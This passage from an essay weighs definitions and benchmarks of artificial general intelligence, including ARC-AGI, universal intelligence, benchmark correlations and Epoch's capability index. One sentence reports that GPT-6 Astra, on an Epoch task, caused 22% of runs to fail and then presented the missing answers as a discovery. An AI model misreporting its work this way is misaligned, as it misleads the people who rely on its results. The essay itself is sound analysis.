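In 2019 Chollet wrote that his test could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems rather than use existing knowledge. He suggested that a program that solved the puzzles as well as people do could also learn a wide range of other human tasks from a few demonstrations. His evidence was that people who do well on similar tests tend to do well on other mental tasks. Like Spearman's findings about pupils, this is weak evidence about machines. Chollet called his claims "highly speculative" and listed the test's unproven validity among its weaknesses.

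ARC Prize's claims about its tests have since varied considerably in strength. Its *ARC-AGI-1* calls the first version an "AGI yardstick". But when OpenAI's o3 did well on that version in December 2024, Chollet wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that the test was "not an acid test for AGI" and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. When ARC Prize released its human results for the third version, it wrote that we did not yet have AGI and that "this dataset is the receipt".

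After GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in September 2026, ARC Prize repeated that a pass would not prove AGI. It pointed out that the games have a narrow format, predictable rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It also admitted that it had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of moves, but Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels.

If solving the test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, "yardstick" is a misleading word, because a machine could get a perfect score and still be far from AGI. It is also unclear what score AGI would require. Most human attempts at the public games ended without a full solution, so a machine as general as an ordinary person might score well below 100%. The makers had a stronger case in March 2026, when the leading models scored below 1%, far less than people typically manage.

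In the same 2024 article, Chollet offered a different criterion. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This has a big advantage over any fixed benchmark, because people can invent new tasks after seeing the system, so developers can't prepare for a known set. But nobody could ever be certain that a machine had met the criterion, because if people stopped finding such tasks, they might not have looked hard enough.

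The criterion might also be too strict, in the same way as French's seagull test. A machine could learn almost anything and still fail the test because of one odd weakness that people don't share. People have odd weaknesses too, and it would be strange to deny that they are generally intelligent because of them. Chollet notes, for example, that people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest, which a simple program can do better.

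### Whether the puzzles are one kind of task

Chollet made an exception for a task that involves learning new skills across a broad range of tasks. His puzzles have many different rules, but each one requires changing one coloured grid into another. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that minor changes can't remove this structure because it is built into the format. Developers can therefore train a system to be good at this kind of problem even if they have never seen the particular puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry, but says one could reasonably reply that the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap.

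That reply explains much better why a failure matters than why a pass does. A machine that can't learn simple rules most people pick up in a few minutes clearly lacks something, but learning them doesn't show that it could also learn to negotiate or run an experiment.

A correct answer to one puzzle may be weak evidence of learning, because the solver usually has only one new grid to complete and so has to apply the rule only once. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether a system that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related problems, which is nearer to what we ordinarily mean by acquiring a skill.

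These objections apply more to the test than to the definition behind it. Chollet also suggested taking a system that plays one video game, testing it on new games of the same type that its developers had never seen, and measuring how much practice it needs on each. We could do the same with languages or office software.

### Whether the test favours human eyes

A person looking at the grid puzzle sees the five copies almost at once. A language model may receive the same grid as a list of numbers, in which a cell and the one below it are far apart. It might fail because it can't detect the shapes, even though it could reason about them well.

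*DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much this matters. Its designers made text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, using short strings in place of grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the unpublished games, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer solved them in fewer steps. But the text versions couldn't keep all of the spatial logic, so they may also have made the games easier to reason about. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 intended planning to matter more, and they have denied that perception was what held the leading models back.

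Chollet acknowledges the test's human bias. He thinks we can measure intelligence only over some chosen range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range we know how to assess. This is a good reason to use the test to compare machines with people. But a machine might fail only because it perceives the world differently, just as a blind person would fail on the grids regardless of how well they reason.

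People may also have more relevant experience than the design assumes. Most adults have played video games, so they may expect levels to get harder and coloured blocks to move when they press a key, and those expectations are not core knowledge. But a language model has probably read a great deal about video games.

### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

Some people would say that even a perfect test of learning measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what a system can do, however it learned to do it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* discusses a similar definition, based on automating most economically valuable work. It calls this a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence", because developers can also produce that kind of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

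People who want to include efficiency have to decide which resource to count. Chollet's formula counts information, but he mentions computing power, time, energy and risk as alternatives. The choice can change whether an AI or a person looks more efficient. Astra needed fewer moves than people to finish most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but its best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

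Neither figure includes what happened before the test. In Chollet's formula, a system's prior knowledge lowers its score, so a model that has been trained on a large part of the internet might score much lower than its number of moves suggests. To avoid this problem, ARC-AGI uses tasks for which such knowledge shouldn't help, but it doesn't measure the knowledge. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* makes a related criticism of the first version of ARC-AGI. Its competitions limited the computing power that entrants could use during the test but not during earlier training, and in 2024 some entrants trained their systems on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

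The two definitions disagree most about tasks that a machine can practise in advance. A patient choosing a surgeon wants one who operates well, and probably doesn't care whether she trained for five years or ten. On the view that only performance matters, a machine that could do every human job would likewise be generally intelligent, even if it had needed a thousand lifetimes of practice. But surgeons sometimes find something during an operation that nobody trained them for, and then it matters a great deal how quickly they can work out what to do. On either definition, a machine that could also cope with jobs nobody had foreseen would have to learn reasonably efficiently.

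## The view that only breadth shows generality

On the fourth view, the only way to establish generality is to test a system on many different kinds of task and see how many it can do. If a program can plan a house move, follow a story and learn a card game, we don't have to infer those abilities from its chess. Most people who hold this view don't mind whether the system learned quickly or needed far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime.

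They still have to decide which tasks to include and how much each one should count, and they have given very different answers.

### Every environment a computer could simulate

The most ambitious answer is to include everything. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Hutter sponsors the compression prize.) An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever responds to it. After each action, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing.

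In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Chess can be described the same way, with a reward for winning.

Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

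$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which can't exceed 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves that environment's weight.

Some weighting like this is needed because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

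Deep Blue does very badly on this measure. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits and that of some guessing game takes 20. Perfect chess adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the total, while earning 1% of the reward in the guessing game adds far more. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue is less intelligent than a crude program that records how much reward each action has brought after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

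Nobody can calculate a score exactly. To be sure we have found the shortest program for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general method for determining which will ever stop.

But we can estimate a score by sampling. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated programs from random bits and used each one as an environment. A particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, so simple environments appear more often without anyone having to calculate *K*. They discarded any program that exceeded a time limit.

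The results depend on the programming language, because a game about lists has a short description in a language designed for lists and a longer one in others. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description, however complex the environment is. But even a 100-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice can matter a great deal for real programs. They chose a very simple language with eight symbols, and expected such languages to favour small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests.

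*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. I think this objection is strong, because looking after a toddler would take an enormous program to describe and so would count for almost nothing.

Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent able to master every simple environment must be an excellent learner, so it could probably cope with toddlers too. That is plausible for an ideal agent, but a real program might be good at small puzzles and little else.

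### Two systems with the same average

Any average score can hide how a system achieved it. In 2021, researchers proposed reporting two numbers instead. *Capability* measures how much a system can do, and *generality* measures how consistently it can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks about words and about shapes, with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10. Program A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Program B solves every word task and no shape tasks, so both programs score 50%.

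To tell them apart, we plot each program's success rate against difficulty. Capability, *C*, is the area under the curve, which is 5 for both programs. If *D* is the average difficulty of the tasks that a program got right, its *spread* is

$$S = \sqrt{C\,(2D - C)}$$

Program A's successes have an average difficulty of 2.5, which gives it a spread of 0. Program B's have an average difficulty of 5, which gives it a spread of 5. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so A's is infinite and B's is 0.2. The measure reflects a real difference between the programs, since A fails only on hard tasks, whereas B fails on shape tasks that a child could do. It does so even if nobody has sorted the tasks into words and shapes.

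Two programs that complete series of letters are a real case of this. They were designed around arithmetic progressions, and they solved some difficult series but missed easy ones with other patterns. Their capability was high, but their generality was lower than most people's.

A program that could do every trivial task and nothing else would also have infinite generality, so we need both numbers. We also need a scale of difficulty, and it is hard to find a neutral one for a mixture of tasks. For example, multiplying two 20-digit numbers is difficult for people but trivial for a calculator.

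In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should measure a model's generality instead of asking whether it is intelligent. They think people who test for intelligence usually assume that it is a real property inside the model and that a fixed set of tasks can reveal it. To show that we need neither assumption, they imagine three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports. Another decides in advance that only handball and badminton are important, and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands.

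The story doesn't prove much, since Dhar and colleagues decided how each robot would turn out. But they are right that we can count what a system does without first settling what intelligence is. They also show that averaging over *n* independent tasks reduces the error in an estimate by a factor of about √*n*. For example, if a model's accuracy typically varies by 20 percentage points from one kind of task to another, an estimate from a single kind could easily be off by 20 points, however many questions we ask. With 25 kinds, the typical error falls to 4 points.

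Their version of the spread formula differs from the original, however, and needs correcting, because it would rate a program that completed every task up to difficulty 10 as less general than one that stopped at 5. They also ask for a "representative" sample of tasks, so somebody still has to decide what the sample should represent.

### Ten abilities borrowed from people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Its tasks test abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The theory has influenced most major intelligence tests for individuals.

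The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
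| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The separate scores are more useful than the total. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, such as a story or a user's preferences, over time. Skill elsewhere could not make up for this, because each ability can add at most 10% to the total. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its total.

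Equal weights prioritize breadth, as Hendrycks and colleagues intended, but other weights would be just as reasonable. Suppose we gave knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning 20% each, and divided the remaining 20% equally among the other six abilities. GPT-5 would then score 79%. If we gave the 20% shares to vision and the three kinds of memory instead, it would score 39%. It would score zero if we multiplied the ten scores together, on the grounds that a mind needs all of these abilities.

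The list is open to question too. It leaves out physical skills because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure only the mind. Like the g factor, it comes from studying differences between people, so it may not divide up a machine's abilities sensibly. The memory tests don't allow external tools, so a model gets no credit for saving notes in a file and consulting them a week later. This is reasonable if we want to know what the model can do unaided, but less so if we want to know what it could do in an office, where people keep notes too.

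In 2007, Legg and Hutter had raised a more basic objection to human tests. They argued that a computer might get a respectable IQ score by using separate tricks for common test questions, and be almost useless for anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they specify abilities instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can keep writing new questions. A developer could still build ten specialised programs, one for each ability, and we would need tasks outside the list to find out whether the programs together could do anything more.

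### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they wrote that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", and that we judge other people's intelligence in the same way.

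Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, described three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Johnson thought that the best models had already reached the first two.

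They argue largely by rejecting requirements that people don't meet either. Nobody knows everything or can do every mental task, and people misremember things confidently. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, but nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They also reject Chollet's emphasis on efficiency, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one year.

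Several philosophers replied on Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that the commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismisses tasks involving movement as a human bias. Will Conner thought that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues had answered that an oracle that only responds to questions could still be intelligent. Conner thought this needed much more argument, which is fair if generality includes running a project as well as advising on one. They also said that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent, but he objected that being intelligent may not be the same as being generally intelligent.

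Tim Maudlin argued that we are right to apply different standards to people and machines. We can usually recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but a glance wouldn't be enough if we knew that many people had been working hard to make imitation fruit. Likewise, we know that other people have brains like ours, and that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text. He is right that this weakens the evidence, just as training for a test does. But it doesn't make the evidence worthless, because we can test a model more closely, just as a shopper can bite into an apple that might be wax.

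Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, complained that such claims confuse benchmark scores, which developers can often inflate, with real-world flexibility. Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro argue in *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* that success on individual tasks isn't sufficient evidence, even when the tasks include open problems in mathematics. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) summarises Capraro's other objections, including that very different processes can produce the same answer. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise traces the commentary's conclusion to functionalism, the theory that what matters about a mind is what it does, not what it is made of.

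Chen and colleagues would agree that one task isn't sufficient, since their argument depends on combining many. It is harder to tell whether the successes are separate evidence. Suppose a model passes five tests, each of which a general system is twice as likely to pass as a narrow one. If the results are independent, they multiply the odds that the model is general by 32, and an observer who started at 5% should move to about 63%. But if one shortcut, such as training on huge numbers of exam questions, would let a narrow model pass all five, the five passes count as little more than one, and the observer should move only to about 10%. A conversation, a mathematics olympiad and a software project are more varied than five exams, but they all involve producing text, so successes at them may not be fully independent either.

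### Whether people are general

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, but Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The group, which includes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, thinks that people are specialised for the tasks that helped their ancestors survive, and seem general to themselves only because they can't see which abilities they lack.

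Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever. He is much better than other people, but ordinary computers now beat him easily. They conclude that he isn't objectively good at chess, and that humans as a species are bad at it. People also can't echolocate like bats.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis thinks a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

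That is surely true, but it refutes only a very demanding idea of generality. If general intelligence means doing or learning many different kinds of task, a person who can cook, argue, repair a bicycle and learn Portuguese has a good deal of it, even if a computer plays chess far better.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search and optimisation in 1997. These theorems prove that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, counting each equally. Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements. Whichever box we open first contains a coin in four of them. If it is empty, whichever box we open next contains a coin in two of the remaining four. No strategy can improve on this, because we learn nothing about the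 other boxes by opening one.

But if coins turn up more often in the middle box, we should look there first. The no-free-lunch theorems apply only when every arrangement is equally likely, and the past would then be useless as a guide to the future. In our world the past is a useful guide, since unsupported objects keep falling and a word that means "bread" on Monday still means it on Tuesday. Legg and Hutter make the same reply about their own measure of intelligence, which gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

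The theorems show that a system can't be good at everything without assumptions that suit the problems it meets. Whether a system could be general in the ordinary sense depends on how many real problems a single set of assumptions can suit, and the theorems don't establish that.

Goldfeder and colleagues separately argue that a system with limited energy does better by concentrating on a few tasks than by spreading its effort over infinitely many. This argument is weaker when learning one task helps with others, as learning to read helps with history and chemistry.

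They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outdo people at any important human task and do useful things that people can't. They would measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's approach. Someone would still have to decide which tasks are important.

### Minds that don't fit on one line

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence comes in degrees, but deny that we can rank minds by how much of it they have. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* they argue that there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weight them. For any formula that gives a system a precise score, someone could devise another formula that is about as plausible but gives a very different score. The three totals for GPT-5 show how easily this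 happens, even when everyone agrees on the ten abilities.

We can sometimes rank two systems without choosing any weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it ranks higher however we weight them. But GPT-5 probably knew more facts than most adults, and was much worse than they are at remembering a conversation from the day before. Whether it was above or below a typical adult overall depends on how we weight those two abilities.

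Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They discuss programs that label photographs correctly until someone changes an image in ways that people can't see. Optical illusions are a similar weakness in people. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggested that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice, whereas critics have taken the programs' mistakes as proof that they never understood anything.

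Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that sceptics can't use a bizarre failure on one task as evidence against general intelligence, and that enthusiasts can't use one success, such as a high IQ score, as evidence for it. This goes a little too far, because by Bayes' rule even a single result can be weak evidence. They are right that one result can't establish much by itself, especially for a machine whose strengths and weaknesses don't go together the way ours do.

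## Does success on one task predict success on others?

We can give many models many tests to see whether those that do well on one also do well on the rest. If they nearly always do, a single test could stand in for many, as Raven's matrices partly do for people. Otherwise, we have to test each kind of task separately, as people who care about breadth recommend.

### Scores that rise together

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. A single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. They avoided calling this factor artificial general intelligence because the models might have acquired a lot of knowledge and skill without being intelligent.

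Later studies have found much the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. Correlations were similar whether or not the two benchmarks came from the same field. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one dimension explained 90% of the variation.

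To see what such a percentage means, suppose we have to replace all of a model's scores with one number, chosen to preserve as much as possible of the differences between models. If there are *n* tests and each pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the best single number captures

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

of the variation. With five tests and a correlation of 0.875, that is 90%. With five unrelated tests it is 20%. So the percentage mostly restates how strong the correlations are, and we need other evidence to find out what causes them.

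Researchers disagree about how many smaller dimensions there are. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, while a 2026 study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks found eight. The number depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding when a factor is too small to count.

### How one index merges many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the idea of a single dimension furthest. In June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. A simple average wouldn't work, because hardly any model has been tested on all the benchmarks, and a model tested only on easy ones would look better than it was.

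Epoch AI instead estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope α for each benchmark. It chooses the values that best fit all the known scores, using the formula

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as models improve. For example, Epoch gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, the same difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

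This lets us compare two models that have never taken the same test. Suppose that an easy test and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, model B scores 73% on the hard one, and model C scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. According to the formula, C is 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and level with the hard test's, so the hard test is 20 points harder. A is level with the easy test's difficulty and B is 10 points above the hard test's, so B is 30 points above A.

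(The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.)

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and tested an early version on 179 models. They acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, but theirs explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

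They also compared the index with estimates from outside it. The research group METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. The index explained 85% of the variation in these estimates (on a logarithmic scale). GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. So a single test predicted performance on a different kind of task fairly well, but a combination of tests usually predicted it better, as Spearman's model would lead us to expect.

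### What the common factor might be

In most of these studies, the models differ greatly in age and size. This can produce a strong correlation between two unrelated abilities. Among children aged four to twelve, for example, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because they are older.

Suppose that models from 2023 average 20 points on both a chess test and a poetry test, and models from 2026 average 80 on both. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and a model's chess score doesn't help predict its poetry score. If we combine equal numbers of models from each year, the correlation between chess and poetry scores is 0.9. Yet someone choosing between two models from 2026 still couldn't use their chess scores to predict which is better at poetry.

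Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for a general factor in the scores of openly available models and found that it mostly reflected a model's size, meaning the number of parameters it adjusts during training. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for size. Size therefore explained only part of the correlation.

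Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. In 96 recent model configurations, the adjustment lowered the leading factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Some of what this removed was real improvement, because newer models are better. The adjusted figure indicates how well one test predicts another among models of about the same age, which is what someone choosing between this month's models needs to know.

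The results also depend on which models researchers include. Epoch AI points out that METR's measurements cover models released from 2019 (GPT-2 XL) to late 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those models in roughly the same order. Benchmarks can differ more in how they rank models released within a year of each other.

Krakauer found signs of such disagreement when he divided the models by period. On four benchmarks, one dimension explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The newer models may be more specialised. But the last group contained only four models, so one or two unusual models could have caused the drop.

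Even a correlation that survives all these corrections might not come from a single general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about people in 1916, in reply to Spearman. If each test draws equally on 50 skills, chosen at random from 100 small, unrelated ones, any two tests will share about 25 skills and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though nobody has a general ability. Thomson's explanation could fit language models even better than people, because companies train them on much of the same text and then work to improve their scores on the same benchmarks.

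Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at apparently unrelated tasks, and developers who improve it make a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

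The two worlds might not look exactly the same, though. After the main dimension, which explained about half the variation in Epoch's data, there was a second, much weaker one. Models at one end were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models furthest towards that end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. This is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on that kind of work and its models hadn't become equally good at mathematics. We can't tell which world we are in from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude a year later, because Anthropic could have trained Claude on a great deal of mathematics in the meantime.

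Small differences of this kind have persisted. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra set a record of 170 when Epoch used only mathematics benchmarks, but was behind by 164 to 167 when Epoch used only software benchmarks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on the paper's benchmark of professional tasks in 11 fields but was bad at software engineering.

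### Predicting a test from the others

Zhu asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that other benchmarks don't. He used results from a public leaderboard in July 2026 for four economic benchmarks and eight others, which covered areas such as science and following instructions. He chose two ways to answer the question before looking at the data, and they gave different answers.

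The first test checked whether economic benchmarks form a factor of their own once we allow for release date, as they should if they measure a separate ability. They didn't. In the second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Summarising the eleven with three numbers instead of one raised this to 81%, so the three numbers must have contained some useful information that the average left out.

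This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since the average predicted scores well and the extra numbers helped only a little. The extra numbers also helped predict the non-economic benchmarks, so they aren't evidence that paid work needs a special ability. Their advantage over the average disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the economic scores less well.

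The structural test was also very hard to pass. Before any correction for date, the leading dimension had a size of 9.53 out of a total of 12, leaving 2.47 for all the others. To count as real under Zhu's rule, a second dimension needed a size of about 1.57, nearly two-thirds of that remainder. A group of models could differ in several useful ways without meeting that standard.

The 77% is probably the most important result for deciding whether one test can replace many. Zhu could explain only 46% from release dates and information about scale, so benchmark scores help predict one another beyond what a model's age and scale can predict. But the 77% comes from an average of eleven tests, three of them economic ones like the hidden test, so it doesn't show that any one of the eleven could have done as well alone.

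### Where the scores come apart

Dhar and colleagues argue that intelligence tests are poor guides to what models can do in practice, and that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They compared scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI with rankings on LMArena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The models with the highest ARC-AGI scores weren't always the ones people preferred.

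This is fairly weak evidence. Two tests with a correlation of 0.8 can still rank many pairs of models differently, so a few reversals on a chart don't mean much. LMArena users may also vote for an answer because it is friendly or nicely laid out. Kearns cites research which found that companies had distorted the LMArena rankings by choosing which of their models' results to report. If a puzzle test fails to predict those rankings, the problem may lie with the rankings.

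Epoch's tests of models on its own office work are more informative. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing charts. They marked the results against the same requirements they would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which fits their similar scores on the index. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, because they would have rejected or sent back all of this work. In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important discovery about the models.

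*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on its tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models were roughly tied at the top of the index. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task.

A gap of 17 points looks like a serious failure of the index, but we should expect gaps of about this size. Suppose that an index explains 77% of the variation in scores on some new task, as Zhu's average did. Two models with exactly the same index score will still typically differ on the task by

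$$\sqrt{2 \times (1 - 0.77)} \approx 0.68$$

standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 20 points, that is about 14 points. An index can therefore be very good at telling strong models from weak ones and of little use for choosing between the two best.

The best models on one test can also be the best on another and still fail it. If three models scored 70%, 80% and 90% on a test of facts, and 5%, 10% and 15% on a test of vision, the correlation would be perfect, but none of the models could see well. A correlation measures whether the models that score higher on one test also score higher on the other, but people who argue about general intelligence usually want to know whether a model that can do one thing can also do another. The models at the top of Epoch's index were among the best at Epoch's work, but they couldn't do it as well as its employees.

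There were no passes, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models can do makes the models look less capable than they are.

### What practice does to the connection

Training for one test can make its score a worse predictor of performance on another, even when the two tests are reliably correlated. In Spearman's model, practice can raise the part of a score that is specific to one test without raising general ability. If two tests have a correlation of 0.56 and someone scores two standard deviations above average on the first, we would expect them to score about 1.1 standard deviations above average on the second. But if they have average general ability and got the high score through coaching that helps only on the first test, we should expect an average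 score on the second.

In 2007, te Nijenhuis and colleagues tested this in humans by combining 64 studies in which a total of nearly 27,000 people took the same set of mental tests twice. They compared how much people improved on each test with the test's loading on g. After statistical corrections, the correlation was −1.00, meaning that the better a test measured general ability, the less people gained by taking it again. We would see the opposite if a rise in general ability had caused the gains, though the result doesn't prove that nobody's general ability rose.

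They also examined people in South Africa who had been coached on Raven's matrices, and found that the questions were less closely related to g after the coaching. So coaching raised scores and also made the test a worse measure of general intelligence, even for comparing people who had all been coached.

Developers also sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a pupil to pass the SAT. But models may not respond to practice the way people do, and researchers can test this directly by training a model on one subject and measuring its performance on others.

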